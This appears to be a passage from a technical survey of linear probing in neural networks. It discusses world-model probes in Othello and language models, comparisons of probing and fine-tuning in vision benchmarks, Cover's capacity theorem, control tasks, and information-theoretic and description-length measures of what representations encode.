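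The freedom to change labels also makes it easy to find a linear representation that means little. Lee and colleagues object that the belief that networks represent features linearly becomes impossible to refute if its defenders can redefine the feature after any counterexample. For example, about one in three random yes-or-no divisions of the days on the weekday circle is linearly decodable. A subtler mistake would be to redefine the Othello board as the discs in their original colours, ignoring all flips. A list of moves already contains this board, so a perfect score would be little evidence that the network tracks the game.

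The relabelling to mine and yours is more convincing than the result of such a search. It applies the same change to all 64 squares. The rules of Othello also independently justify it, since a move's legality depends on which discs belong to the player to move, not on whether that player is Black or White. Most importantly, results from the edits and the separately trained networks could have contradicted it. A researcher who relabels a target after a failed probe needs evidence of this kind in addition to an improved probe score.

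### Later tests of the Othello claims

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that did not depend on probes. They argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations, and that 64 separate classifiers do not show how a network arranges the board as a whole. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, to predict Othello moves. After training on the full set of synthetic games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent, and for models trained on championship games it was at least 21.9 percent.

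To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. After mapping, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. The probes and edits are still better evidence, because the maps compare the models with each other and not with the board, and the comparison includes no untrained network. The models compared had also seen only 20,000 games each, and those trained on synthetic games still made illegal predictions 27 to 38 percent of the time. A correct representation of the board shared by all the models can therefore hardly explain why their activations were similar.

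*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether the board influences what a network learns next by retraining Othello models on small datasets with randomly generated outputs. The original models played legal moves nearly all the time, but the retrained models' predictions for other inputs did not follow the state of the board. This does not contradict the editing results, because a network can use the board to choose moves without relying on it in a new task. However, calling the board the network's "world model" may suggest more than the evidence supports.

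### Weekdays and months on circles

Large language models don't come with a program that computes all their variables, but some of their inputs have a known structure, such as the order of the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They trained sparse autoencoders on Mistral 7B, used existing ones for GPT-2, and grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions. In the reconstructions from some groups, the days of the week or the months of the year lay in calendar order around a circle.

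Engels and colleagues then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions about weekdays and months, such as which day is two days from Monday. The models answered 31 and 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and 125 and 143 of the 144 month questions. To find the circle in the activations, they fitted linear probes for its two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the day's angle. They then moved the activations to the point on the circle for a different day and replaced the rest of the activations with their average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in all the activations from a prompt about the other day.

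Both coordinates are therefore good linear targets, and together they identify the day. The number of the day is a poor target, since a linear readout from an ideal circle has an R² of only 0.66, or 0.63 for months numbered 0 to 11. These limits apply only to a probe restricted to the circle. A layer of Mistral 7B has thousands of activations, and if the seven days span six dimensions, a probe on the full vector can fit any numbering of them exactly. That fit depends on differences between the days outside the circle, and if these are small, the shrinkage bias will be large.

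Engels and colleagues considered the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a two-dimensional subspace, but not in the sense that each feature has a single direction. They also reported that phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in three models and found seven separate states instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

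Of the variation between hours, 99.8 percent lay outside the plane of the weekdays. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation along the circle, the hour that the model predicted for an event hardly changed. Moving it along the direction outside this plane that separated late from early times shifted the prediction by one to two hours. A probe for the time of day therefore has to read directions outside the plane, even though a smooth curve through the seven days seems to leave room for the hours. A probe fitted to the seven days can assign an angle to any point between them, but that angle need not correspond to anything the network uses.

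### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activations for a number a as a weighted sum of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)  for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and "helix" here also refers to the version with four circles. The T = 10 circle repeats every ten numbers, so it tracks the last digit, while the T = 2 circle separates even from odd numbers. The fit predicts the activations from the number, which is the reverse of a probe, but inverting it gives a linear readout of each function.

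To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, they ran it on addition problems with one number changed. They then replaced the activations for the changed number with those the helix predicts for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. The helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original activations and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A control helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result can't be explained by a nine-function formula being flexible enough to match anything.

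A linear probe can reasonably target the number a itself, because GPT-J's activations along their strongest direction are nearly linear in a from 0 to 99. This relation breaks at 100, so a probe fitted to two-digit numbers can't be trusted with three-digit ones. Evenness is also a good target, since cos(πa) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A linear classifier can also pick out multiples of 5, because cos(2πa/5) is 1 for them and at most 0.31 for other numbers.

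The last digit, treated as a number from 0 to 9, is harder to read out linearly because, like the day number, it jumps from its highest value to its lowest between neighbours on its circle. If the activations contained only the circle with T = 10, the best linear readout would have an R² of 0.63. The other components of the helix raise it to 0.84. The remaining variance comes from oscillations with periods of 10/3 and 5/2, which the helix leaves out.

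Kantamneni and Tegmark don't claim that the helix describes everything the models represent about numbers. For multiplication by 1.5, for example, the helix raised the correct logit by 5.16, while the same number of principal components raised it by 6.65. The activations therefore contain other structure that matters for this task, so a linear target that fails on the ideal helix might still succeed on the real activations.

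### Tokens stored by magnitude

A linear probe can still read the two coordinates of a circle. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) describe less accessible codes in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector, to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks stored tokens from different positions along the same directions, but at a different magnitude for each position.

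Suppose one activation stores two digits, d₁ and d₂, as the decimal d₁ + d₂/10, so that 3 followed by 7 becomes 3.7. If the digits are random and independent, a linear probe predicts the first with an R² of 0.99 and the second with an R² of 0.01. Subtracting the whole-number part easily recovers the second digit, but this step is nonlinear. A linear probe can predict the combined number perfectly, but this doesn't help someone who wants the second digit.

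Csordás and colleagues tested for both kinds of code by editing the state and checking whether the network then produced the intended sequence. To test for the linear code, they searched for a separate subspace for each position and swapped its contents between two sequences. To test for the magnitude code, they subtracted one token's vector and added another's, both scaled according to the position.

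| Size of the state vector | Sequences repeated correctly | Linear edit succeeds | Magnitude edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

They also tried linear subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Edits in these subspaces succeeded 97 percent of the time with 256 dimensions, but about 1 percent with 64 or fewer. The same search did find linear subspaces in a small control network that produced its output differently, so the search method probably did not cause the failures.

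The token at a given position is thus a good linear target in the largest networks, but no separate subspace holds it in the smallest. The experiment did not measure probe accuracy, so some linear probes might still succeed in the smallest networks. For example, the token with the largest magnitude might be readable, like the first digit in 3.7.

A plausible reason that linear edits are unreliable in smaller networks is that those networks have too few dimensions. A network would need 9 × 29 = 261 dimensions to make every grouping of 30 symbols linearly separable at each of nine positions, and the linear edits began to work reliably between 256 and 512. The agreement may be a coincidence, because a network can tell 30 symbols apart with far fewer dimensions. Both kinds of edit work in the largest networks, so a successful nonlinear edit does not rule out a linear code in the same activations.

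## Benchmark comparisons of frozen and retrained vision networks

For photographs, no short program computes the variables that a network should represent, so researchers compare a linear probe's accuracy with the accuracy the same network reaches after fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, they add a new output layer, the head, to a pretrained network and run gradient descent on the head and all the earlier weights together. In linear probing, they train only the head.

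### The gap between probing and fine-tuning

*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), a benchmark for models of satellite images, describes probing as a test of how much relevant information the pretrained features hold, and fine-tuning as a test of how well the network adapts. If a representation already suits the target, fine-tuning has little to improve, so the gap between the two scores is a rough measure of the mismatch between the representation and the target.

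One reason it is rough is that fine-tuning can reduce lost information, nonlinear coding and shrinkage bias all at once, so the gap doesn't reveal which of them was responsible. Fine-tuning also makes errors of its own. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, calculated these for a linear model with fewer training examples than input dimensions. If θ_S are the pretrained weights and θ_T the weights of the new target, gradient descent ends at

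w = P∥θ_T + P⊥θ_S

where P∥ projects onto the directions that the training examples span and P⊥ onto all the others. The model adopts the new weights where it has data and keeps the old ones elsewhere. A ridge probe shrinks its weights towards zero, whereas fine-tuning in this model shrinks them towards their pretrained values. The remaining error is the difference between old and new weights along the directions without data, weighted by the variance of the inputs there.

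In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions, 50 of them strong, Shachaf and colleagues confined this difference to either the strong directions or the weak ones. With very few examples, a difference along the strong directions caused more error than one along the weak directions. With more examples it caused less, and its error reached zero well before there were 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning thus also learns strong directions first, and its score is not an upper limit on what a representation could support.

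### Last-layer probes on older networks

*More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) compares the test errors of three ways of using ResNets, a family of image networks, that had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The three methods are fitting a linear regression to the last layer, fine-tuning the whole network, and using an intermediate method based on gradient features.

| Dataset and network | Last-layer regression | Gradient features | Fine-tuning |
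|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

A gradient feature is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one of its weights, so a ResNet has millions of them. If every weight changes slightly, the output changes by approximately the sum of these derivatives, each multiplied by the change in its weight. A linear regression on gradient features therefore approximates fine-tuning that changes the weights only slightly. The derivatives with respect to the head's weights are the last layer's activations, so last-layer regression is the special case in which all other weights stay fixed.

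A weighted sum of gradient features, computed from the same frozen weights, closed 66 to 83 percent of the gap. The last-layer probe's large error therefore came mainly from reading only one layer, and much less from any need for the network to learn new features.

These numbers come from networks that are now old, and the gap is often smaller with newer pretraining. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) reports results for CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. A linear probe on CLIP classified 79.7 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.7 percent for the fine-tuned network.

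### Estimating test error from training data

The formula of Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan predicts a ridge probe's error from the true variances and the true target, neither of which a researcher knows. Wei and colleagues tested generalised cross-validation (GCV), an estimator from the 1970s that needs only the training data:

estimated test error = training error / (1 − s/n)²

s = Σᵢ η̂ᵢ / (η̂ᵢ + λ/n)

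Here n is the number of labels and η̂ᵢ is the variance of the training activations along direction i. Each term in s is the share the probe keeps in one direction, so s is the effective number of weights it uses. With 1,000 labels, s = 500 and a training error of 0.10, the estimate is 0.10/0.5² = 0.40.

The formula is a simplified form of leave-one-out cross-validation, which refits the probe without each example in turn and measures the error on that example. For ridge regression, these errors can be computed without refitting by dividing each training error by 1 minus the influence that the example's label has on its own prediction. GCV replaces these individual influences with their average, s/n.

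On gradient features from five combinations of network and dataset, more than 90 percent of the estimates were within 0.09 of the true error, in both absolute and relative terms. Their correlation with the true error was at least 0.979. An estimate based on the length of the weight vector correlated negatively with the true error in every case, because the weights grow and the error falls as labels accumulate. For an estimate based mainly on the variances, with two constants fitted to the true errors, the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.98.

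Wei and colleagues also prove that GCV converges to the true error under an assumption from random matrix theory. The guarantee weakens as the penalty shrinks, and the estimates were slightly less accurate at small penalties. GCV also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it can't detect a confound or a distribution shift.

### Pretraining and alignment

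Wei and colleagues found that pretraining helped by improving task-model alignment, the share of the target's power in the strongest directions of the gradient features. The variance of these features was spread over more directions in pretrained networks than in networks with random weights, which by itself should make learning slower. This contradicts the common explanation that pretraining helps by compressing images into a few dimensions.

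Their estimates for CIFAR-100, with the directions numbered from strongest to weakest, show how the two effects combine:

| Quantity | Random weights | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance ηᵢ | falls as i^−1.48 | falls as i^−1.26 |
| Squared target weight θᵢ² | grows as i^0.47 | grows as i^0.13 |
| Target's power ηᵢθᵢ² | falls as i^−1.02 | falls as i^−1.13 |
| Measured squared error with n labels | falls as n^−0.014 | falls as n^−0.124 |

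The small difference between −1.02 and −1.13 greatly changes the learning curve. Ten times as many labels reduce the squared error by only 3 percent with random weights, but by 25 percent after pretraining. The benefit depends on the target. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, the error exponent changed only from −0.166 to −0.188. All these measurements concern gradient features, so they do not show that the last layer's alignment improves as much.

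### Fine-tuning under distribution shift

Kumar and colleagues compared probing and fine-tuning on ten pairs of datasets in which the test images differ from the training images. In one pair, for instance, the training images are sketches and the test images are photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. They also measured accuracy on new images of the familiar kind. The averages were:

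| Method | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, are close replicas of the original data that other researchers built. The probe's largest advantage was on the sketches, where it scored 79.7 percent on the shifted images and fine-tuning scored 55.5 percent. It even won on familiar sketches, 89.4 to 84.5 percent, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images.

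Kumar and colleagues attribute the losses to feature distortion. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and one feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and predicts v · h. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is ideal for the true target, 2x₁ + 2x₂. x₂ is 0 in all training examples.

1. A linear probe changes only v. It finds v = 2 and is correct for every input, including those with a nonzero x₂.
2. Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60.
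3. The weight b₂ has no effect on the training examples, so its gradient is zero and it stays at 1.
4. The fine-tuned network now predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It is perfect on the training data and wrong as soon as x₂ differs from 0.

The head has adapted to a feature that changed for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones. Fitting the probe first prevents this. Fine-tuning then starts at v = 2 with no training error, so the gradients are zero and the feature doesn't change. When the pretrained features are imperfect, some training error remains after the probe, and fine-tuning can reduce it with smaller changes to the features. Those changes are also why fine-tuning usually does better on familiar images.

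For linear networks with nearly perfect features, Kumar and colleagues prove that fine-tuning does worse than the probe under distribution shift throughout training, so stopping early can't help. Real networks behaved similarly. Even when the researchers used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached 61.3 percent accuracy and the probe 67.1 percent. The proof that starting fine-tuning from the probe avoids distorting the features is weaker, because it covers only perfect features, with which the probe alone already makes no errors.

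They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features on Living-17, a set of animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones, which agrees with the theory, though the difference is only 13 percent. Fitting the probe before fine-tuning had a much clearer effect, reducing the distance to about a twentieth.

The probe's advantage under distribution shift requires good features. With features from MoCo-v1, an older training method, fine-tuning could beat the probe there too. The gap between the two therefore measures misalignment only for a particular set of test inputs, and a negative gap, where the probe does better, may mean that fine-tuning damaged an already suitable representation.

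### Ranking networks by probe score

Researchers have long used probe scores on ImageNet to rank networks trained without labels. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE), which challenged this practice. An MAE hides 75 percent of an image's patches, and its encoder processes the visible ones. A smaller network, the decoder, then reconstructs the missing pixels. After training, researchers discard the decoder and use the encoder's activations.

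The table compares MAE with three other methods for pretraining ViT-Base, a medium-sized vision transformer. DINO and MoCo v3 train the network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture, while BEiT trains it to predict codes for hidden patches. The probe accuracies come from a compilation in *Stare at What You See* (2022), and the fine-tuning accuracies come from He and colleagues.

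| Training method | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| MAE | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| BEiT | 56.7% | 83.2% |

The probe scores span 21.5 points, while the fine-tuning scores span less than one. DINO has the highest probe score and the lowest fine-tuning score. With the larger ViT-Large, MAE scored 85.9 percent after fine-tuning, compared with 84.1 percent for MoCo v3. MAE was also clearly better at locating objects in photographs.

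He and colleagues then fine-tuned only the last few blocks of the ViT-Large encoder, each of which consists of an attention step and a small neural network. MAE's accuracy was 73.5 percent with a linear probe, 79.1 percent when they retrained only the small network in the last block, and 81.0 percent when they retrained the whole block. The layers below stayed frozen, so their output already contained the information behind these gains in nonlinear form. MoCo v3 was more accurate than MAE with a linear probe but less accurate when at least one block was retrained.

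Some design changes also affect probe accuracy much more than fine-tuned accuracy. Deepening the decoder of a masked autoencoder (MAE) from one block to eight raised probe accuracy from 65.5 to 73.5 percent, while fine-tuned accuracy stayed between 84.8 and 84.9 percent. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder's last layers specialise in reconstructing pixels, and that a deeper decoder does more of this reconstruction, so the encoder's final layer can represent features closer to object categories.

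With few labels, retraining may fail to recover the nonlinear information. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) confirms that retraining the last block helps MAE, but reports that the largest MAE model then overfits so badly on small training sets that only a linear probe is usable.

### Splitting the probe's error

Dubois and colleagues give a more detailed account of such rankings by splitting each probe's error into four parts. They estimate these from differences between successive error rates:

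- The training error of the same architecture trained directly on the labels measures the limits of the architecture.
- The probe's own training error minus that figure is the usability error.
- The probe's error on images that the network saw in pretraining but the probe did not, minus the probe's training error, measures the effect of limited labels.
- The error on entirely new images, minus the previous error, measures the effect of limited pretraining images.

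For the two ViT-Base networks, the parts in percentage points are:

| Source of error | MoCo v3 | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Usability | 10.12 | 20.42 |
| Limited labels | 10.38 | 9.46 |
| Limited pretraining images | 2.36 | 3.12 |
| Total | 23.86 | 34.00 |

MAE's deficit of about 10 points is almost entirely usability error. Among the 169 networks, those trained to reconstruct their input generally had high usability error. Reconstruction rewards a network for preserving information but not for making categories linearly decodable. MAE's usability error falls as the network gets larger, to 9.23 points in ViT-Large and 6.03 in ViT-Huge.

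The usability figures are probably somewhat too low, because an overfitted probe has a smaller training error than the best linear readout would have with unlimited labels. The method therefore counts some approximation bias as an effect of limited labels.

Rankings also change with the number of labels. When the probe uses all ImageNet labels, the ViT-Huge MAE and the ViT-Base MoCo v3 have nearly equal errors, 24.0 and 23.9 percent. With three labelled images per class, the errors are about 73 percent for the MAE and 46 percent for MoCo v3. In each of the five groups of networks that Dubois and colleagues compared, the best network with all labels differed from the best with three labelled images per class.

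The choice of activations within one network also involves this trade-off. For a small vision transformer trained with the MUGS method, reducing the representation from 1,536 to 384 activations lowered the probe's accuracy from 77.3 to 77.0 percent with all labels, but raised it from 49.6 to 57.9 percent with only three labels per class. A probe on fewer activations can express fewer targets, but it has fewer weights to estimate.

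### Storms and small lesions in current models

Newer networks still fail on targets that differ from the categories in standard benchmarks. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026) introduce TC-Bench in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*. It contains infrared satellite images of 2,601 tropical cyclones from 1980 to 2024. They probed frozen vision models for the air pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They classed storms as intense below 980 hectopascals, where a visible eye becomes common. Linear probes on all the image models made larger errors on intense storms than on moderate ones, even with equal numbers of both.

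Yao and colleagues fitted two nonlinear probes to DINOv3-base, the model with the best linear results, to test whether it encoded pressure, but nonlinearly. The errors below are average absolute errors divided by the standard deviation of pressure.

| Probe on DINOv3-base | Moderate storms | Intense storms |
|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.382 | 0.473 |
| Small transformer | 0.284 | 0.503 |

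Both probes also did worse on intense storms, which suggests that the representation has lost information about their pressure. The images still contain some of this information, since a small ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the same task had an error of 0.4 on intense storms. That error was scaled by the spread of pressure in the ResNet's own test set, so the comparison is approximate. The activations for intense storms were also unusually similar to one another and varied along about 60 percent fewer effective dimensions.

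This evidence is not proof. The transformer probe did better than the small network on moderate storms and slightly worse on intense ones, so overfitting may account for some of its error. Yao and colleagues do not claim that nonlinear probes can never recover the pressure. Not all frozen models show this loss. A linear probe on V-JEPA2, which processes video clips, had an error of 0.334 on intense storms, lower than the ResNet's. Several successive images may contain more information about pressure than one, so it is unclear whether the lower error comes from V-JEPA2's training or its input.

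In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) located a similar failure more precisely. They added tiny dots, lines or blurred areas to half of their chest X-rays and trained linear probes to recognise the altered images. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image. For all five vision transformers, including a DINOv3 model with seven billion parameters, probes on the summary vector had an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.524, hardly better than guessing. Probes on the vectors of the altered patches, from the same run of the network, had an AUROC of about 1.

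The network had therefore detected the change, but a linear probe couldn't recover it from the summary. Averaging the patch vectors didn't help with the smallest alterations. If an image has 256 patches, a change in one of them is divided by 256 in the average, so the target lies along an extremely weak direction. Muthyala and colleagues conclude that the summary discards the signal. Linear probes alone can't establish this, since the summary might hold the signal in nonlinear form.

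The successful probes also had an advantage, because the researchers specified which part of the image to use. For real lesions that radiologists had marked, probes on the marked regions had an AUROC of at least 0.899 for every model and lesion type. Probes on the summary vector had AUROCs up to 0.243 lower for small lesions than for large ones of the same type. The same summary vectors gave AUROCs of up to 0.913 for conditions that affect a larger part of the image, such as an enlarged heart, so a benchmark made up of such conditions would not have revealed the problem.

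Chance differences between training sets probably explain little of the disagreement among benchmarks. *FOCUS* (2026) refitted linear probes on 16 models of retinal images, using ten random resamples of the training data. Each model's average AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004. The source of the images matters much more. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) used linear probes on 15 frozen networks to classify blood cells. On familiar images, every type of linear probe scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight. But the networks' ranking on these images correlated at only 0.13 to 0.38 with their ranking on the most different dataset. Changing the probes' regularization penalty by a factor of a million did not remove the discrepancy. Rankings based on each image's nearest neighbours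 were more consistent across datasets on average.

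## Controlled tests of high probe scores

A high probe score can be misleading because the probe may have memorised its labels or learned another property that varies with them. Training the probe on random labels shows how well it can memorise, but detecting the other property requires data in which the two properties vary separately.

### The number of labellings a linear probe can fit

Suppose a layer has d activations and a probe without an intercept has to sort N inputs into two classes. There are 2ᴺ ways to label the inputs. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these labellings a linear boundary can separate without error:

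C(N, d) = 2 · [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

The count requires only that the activation vectors be in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (1967), credit the first proof to the nineteenth-century mathematician Schläfli.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one input at a time. A boundary that separates the first N inputs puts the new one on one side or the other, so at least one label for it works. Both labels work if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new input, because a tiny shift then moves the input to either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one dimension, so this is possible for C(N, d − 1) labellings. Hence

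C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

A single input can have either label, so C(1, d) = 2, and repeating the step gives the formula.

An intercept counts as one more activation that always equals 1. The four corners of the square in the product example therefore have C(4, 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16, and the other two are the product and its negative. The formula also gives C(7, 3) = 44 separable labellings for the seven weekdays.

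When N is no larger than d, the sum contains every term and C(N, d) = 2ᴺ, so a linear probe can fit any labelling. With 750 inputs and 5,120 activations, it can fit any of the 2⁷⁵⁰ (about 6 × 10²²⁵) possible labellings. Basic algebra gives the same result, because 750 independent equations in 5,120 unknown weights have a solution for any right-hand side. The probe can therefore also fit any 750 numerical labels with an R² of 1. Since perfect training accuracy is possible whatever the labels are, it is not evidence of what the layer represents.

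At N = 2d, a linear boundary can separate exactly half of all labellings. In high dimensions, this share falls abruptly as N passes 2d. With 5,120 activations, a linear boundary can separate about 99 percent of the labellings of 10,000 inputs but only about 0.6 percent of those of 10,500. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two inputs per weight. A strong penalty on large weights lowers this capacity, and so do duplicate activation vectors, which violate general position.

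Cover called a new input ambiguous if one error-free boundary puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. With no more than d training inputs, every new input in general position is ambiguous. A perfect fit therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on held-out data. That accuracy depends on regularities in the data and on which boundary the training method picks, so it is evidence of some regularity.

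### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well even on held-out sentences by memorising words, because most of the words in those sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could learn separately that "the" is a determiner and "company" is a noun. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this ability. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn according to the frequencies of the real tags, and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising each word and recalling its tag. Apart from lucky guesses, its accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that occurred in training. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

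Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers on top of context-free word vectors. They trained on about 40,000 sentences with 45 different tags. For ELMo's first recurrent layer, the results were:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
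| Neural, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Its small advantage on real tags may therefore come from its greater capacity. The linear probe also memorised a great deal, since frequent words make up most of any text. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, switches off random units during training. It slightly lowered the large neural probe's selectivity, to 4.1. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training sentences and a suitable penalty on large weights all raised selectivity.

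The probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the neural probe tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun more often than the linear probe did. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the neural probe picked up separate signs of plurality and of proper names and combined them. If so, the probe made the combination, and the network need not represent it.

The more accurate probe isn't always the more selective one. In another task, probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the vectors of two words, was right for 89.0 percent of words and a neural probe for 92.3 percent. The neural probe did better still on the control task, at 93.0 percent, so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang still consider a neural probe reasonable here, because a bilinear function apparently misses some syntactic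 information.

Their most surprising result comes from comparing layers. The table shows the linear probe's part-of-speech results, including those for an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layer | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

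Probes on the first layer predict parts of speech most accurately, and probes on the second do hardly better than those on an untrained layer, but the second layer's probes clearly have the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang propose that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and helps the probes there. This is plausible, but the control task measures only how easily a probe can use word identity, and a probe trained on real tags may not rely on it to the same extent.

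### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at memorising. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a tag T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T|R) is the uncertainty left once the representation is known. A probe's average cross-entropy on new data can't be lower than H(T|R), apart from sampling error, so subtracting that cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the representation carries about the tag. A better probe gives a tighter bound, however complex the probe is. On this view, saying that the probe learns the task is no different from saying that the representation encodes the answer.

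They also object to the design of control tasks. A lookup table is the best possible solution to a control task, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always gets the same random tag.

Pimentel and colleagues instead kept the real labels and degraded the representation. They compared vectors from a multilingual version of BERT, a language model from 2018, with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. An English tag has an entropy of 3.61 bits. Their best neural probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, so context contributed 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic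 probes* (2020) shows that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent as long as the control is random.

In Basque, BERT appeared to contain 0.06 bits less information than fastText. This difference must come from imperfect probes and limited data, because a BERT vector almost certainly identifies its word and so determines the fastText vector. Even the best available probe therefore partly measures how easy the information is to extract.

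The argument for powerful probes is correct if the goal is to measure how much information a representation contains. But Pimentel and colleagues also prove that BERT's vectors for a whole sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, provided that no two sentences get the same vectors. A researcher would therefore learn only about the language from a perfect probe, not about BERT. They conclude that future work should define ease of extraction more rigorously.

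### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose such a measure. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob all the labels. If a simple rule connects the representations to the labels, the message can be short.

One of their two methods, the online code, works in steps:

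1. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block. A label with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions are cheap.
4. They retrain on the larger set and repeat until all labels have arrived.

A probe that learns from few examples yields a shorter code than one that learns more slowly, even if both reach the same final accuracy. The measure is therefore closely related to the learning curve, and it penalises targets along weak directions, which take more labels to learn. The other method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights as well as the labels. The two methods gave similar results.

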